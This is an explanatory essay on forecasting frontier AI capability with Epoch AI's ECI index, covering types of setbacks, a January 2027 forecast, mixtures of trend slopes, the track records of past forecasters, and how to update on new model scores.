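Setbacks differ in how much they should change a forecast. During a flat frontier, research continues but no model sets a record for a while, and the next record returns to the trend. An interruption stops the work itself, and growth then resumes at the old rate from a later start. With a lower slope, new records keep coming but the gains shrink. The table shows the points gained by a measure that normally rises by 14 a year, where the flat frontier and the interruption each last six months and the lower slope is 6 a year:

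| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setback | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Flat frontier | 0 | 0 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Interruption | 0 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Lower slope | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

After six months, the lower slope looks like the mildest setback. After two years, it has caused a loss of 16 points, compared with 7 for the interruption and none for the flat frontier.

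The top ECI score barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus set the next record, 126.5, in February 2024, and OpenAI's o1 had raised it to 142.7 by that December. Models below the frontier kept improving during the flat stretch. Anthropic's best score rose by 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024, and Meta's best Llama score rose by 9 points in the nine months from July 2023.

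GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of the line Epoch AI later fitted, so its rivals spent much of that time catching up. A burst can therefore cause the flat stretch that follows it. The scores are also imprecise, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, so the frontier may have been slightly less flat than it looks.

A shorter flat stretch came in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June. Among the models released over the next two months, none that Epoch AI had scored beat it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line, or about seven weeks behind. GPT-6 Astra pushed the record back above the line in September.

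A lower slope usually needs a lasting cause, such as slower growth in computing power. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that slows capability growth roughly in proportion. If the slope had dropped, each new record score would fall further below the old trend line. Progress among models behind the frontier would probably slow too, which did not happen in 2023.

A short interruption, such as OpenAI's pause in September 2026, should hardly change a forecast. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. At 14 points a year, the frontier would lose only 0.4 points of progress in those 11 days even if every company had stopped. One company's pause delays the frontier only if that company would have set the next record. Some of the lost time may also be recovered, because staff can plan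 experiments while training is halted. Losing a year's supply of chips would matter more, because it could both delay progress and slow it afterwards.

### A forecast for January 2027

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives an ECI score of about 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. To get the range, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark data 500 times and fitted a new line each time. Each line has an intercept a, a slope b and a typical distance s between the models and the line. For each one, the chance that a new record on date t scores below x is

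F((x − a − b × t) ÷ s)

where F is the cumulative form of Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with wide tails that suits small samples. Epoch AI averaged this chance over all 500 lines, then took the scores at which the average reached 5% and 95%.

The range describes a record-setting model released on that day, which is slightly different from the record standing on that day. On a random date between September 2024 and June 2026, the latest record was about a month old on average, so a forecast of the standing record should be about a point below the line. More importantly, all 500 lines are straight and cover the same months, so the range doesn't account for the chance that the slope will change.

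The central forecast of 170 for 1 January is already too low, unless Epoch AI revises its scores. In late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the record at 169. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Since the frontier never falls, later releases cannot bring it back down to 170. The trend line predicts 167.9 for 9 November, with a range that ends at about 173.9. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the line, which does not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, five months later.

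Such revisions can be large enough to matter. GPT-6 Astra's published score rose from 166 to 169 within weeks of its release. Epoch AI then changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. If recent scores are 2 points higher than they would have been on September's version of the index, Fable 5.2 was only three and a half months ahead. A clean comparison would require refitting the whole line to current scores. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that the result is "just one data point".

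### Mixing several slopes

One way to allow for a change of slope is to combine several lines, each weighted by its probability. As an illustration, give a 60% chance to the current slope of 14 points a year and a 20% chance to a return to 6, the rate for non-reasoning models. Give the remaining 20% to a slope of 27, which is roughly what would follow if METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic applied to the whole frontier. The average slope barely changes:

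0.6 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 27 = 15

The range changes much more. The next table starts from 170 on 1 January 2027 and gives every line a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which roughly matches the width of Epoch AI's range.

| 1 January | 14 a year, 90% range | Mixture, mean | Mixture, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 179–189 | 185 | 174–199 |
| 2029 | 193–203 | 200 | 180–226 |
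| 2030 | 207–217 | 215 | 186–253 |

The mixture's range is two and a half times as wide as the single-slope range after one year and nearly seven times as wide after three. Almost all of the extra width comes from not knowing the slope, and more precise scores would not remove it. The table starts from the trend line because Fable 5.2's lead may be temporary. Since that model has already scored 174, a score at the bottom of the 2028 range would mean more than a year without a new record, a longer gap than the one after GPT-4.

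By 2030 the three slopes lead to scores near 188, 212 and 251, with little chance of anything around 230. Even the wide range doesn't show that gap, so a forecaster should also publish the separate cases and their weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using forecasts to lay out several futures worth preparing for instead of one date to plan around. It compares this to defence planning, in which governments prepare for unlikely events if the consequences would be serious.

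Averaging the growth rates gives the wrong date for reaching a given level. From 170, the index would take 5 years to reach 200 at the slowest rate, 2.1 years at the middle rate and 1.1 years at the fastest. The weighted average of these times is 2.5 years, but growth at the average rate of 15 points a year would take only 2. The slow case adds more time than the fast case saves, so forecasters should work out the date in each case before averaging.

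The weights are the weakest part of the method. The ECI record has had one clear break in under four years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 24% chance of another in any year and a 56% chance over three years. One break is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it suggests that putting 40% of the weight on other slopes is not too much for a forecast to 2030. The fast slope is also uncertain. Using dprkay's ratio of 1.63 instead of METR's 1.9 would lower it to 23 points a year and the top of the 2030 range from 253 to 241.

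### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of AGI are hard to score because the event has not happened. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. We can still see how much the forecasts change. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question about the same event can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

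Forecasters who used all the available evidence would not expect their next revision to go in a particular direction, because if they did, they could revise their forecast now. Yet surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This suggests that the older forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress, but the shared shift is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models.

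Some shorter forecasts can now be checked. The table includes one from Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI. In late 2025 they estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. The predicted score below extends that rate forward from GPT-5.

| Forecaster | Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita, 2011 | First superhuman Go program | 2015 | 2016 |
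| Epoch AI, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 90% | about 81% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 75% | about 40% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ECI record, 9 November 2026 | about 166 | 174 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |

The forecasts for 2025 were too high and those for 2026 were too low, so these forecasters were not consistently biased towards fast or slow progress. Cotra's forecast was more useful than its central value alone, because she gave a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. Ho and colleagues' forecast would have reached only 170 even at the top of their 95% range for the slope, about 16 points a year.

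Ho and colleagues also have an open forecast of a 17-week time horizon by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of their range for the slope is about 1.5 times the bottom, but the top of their range for the horizon is more than 11 times the bottom. The horizon grows exponentially as the index rises, so modest uncertainty about the index becomes very large uncertainty about working time.

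*AI 2027* is harder to judge because its central events are due in 2027. Naam found its predicted horizons far too long for employees' real work, but his comparison doesn't show whether the scenario overestimated how fast test scores would rise. Testing the scenario's most important claim, that AI would speed up AI research, requires evidence about the pace of research inside the companies.

It takes many results to tell good calibration from bad. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are accurate, about one in ten results should fall outside them. But if the ranges are too narrow and contain only 70% of results, ten independent forecasts still have a 15% chance of producing at most one miss, which would look like good calibration. AI forecasts are far from independent, because an unexpected acceleration makes many of them wrong at once.

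### When to accept a new slope

New scores should change the weights gradually. If each prediction has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−(score − prediction)² ÷ 18)

after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that any change of slope began on 9 June 2026, where the data behind Epoch AI's line end. Fable 5.2's score then has this effect:

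| Slope | Starting weight | Prediction for 9 November | Weight after a score of 174 | Weight if the score had been 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 164.5 | under 1% | 2% |
| 14 | 60% | 167.9 | 28% | 55% |
| 27 | 20% | 173.3 | 72% | 43% |

In this calculation, a single model makes the fastest slope the most likely, but a revision of 2 points would make the old slope the most likely again. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a one-off jump. If we started with 50% on the old slope instead of 60%, and put the other 10% on a jump of 6 points followed by growth at the old rate, the fastest slope would end at 54% and the jump at 28%.

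Scores from later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper slope, because a slope of 27 points a year would widen the gap above the old line by about a point a month. If each score has an error of 3 points, the measured change in the gap has an error of about 4.2 points. A widening of 6.5 points after six months would be suggestive, and nearly 10 points after nine months would be fairly convincing. Several good scores in between would shorten the wait.

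nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, so a forecaster should fit each company's models separately before concluding that the whole field has changed pace. If only Anthropic is above its old line, the frontier may follow Anthropic's slope as long as the cause of its speed-up lasts. If OpenAI and Google also rise above theirs, a general cause becomes more likely. A matching change in time horizons, or on tasks companies have not trained for, would make it less likely that the index itself had changed.

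Forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds, because almost any score can seem to fit a favourite theory afterwards. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. The three explanations of Fable 5.2 imply different ECI records on 9 August 2027, nine months after its release: near 179 if the model merely arrived early on the old trend, near 185 if it marked a lasting jump, and near 194 if it began a new slope.
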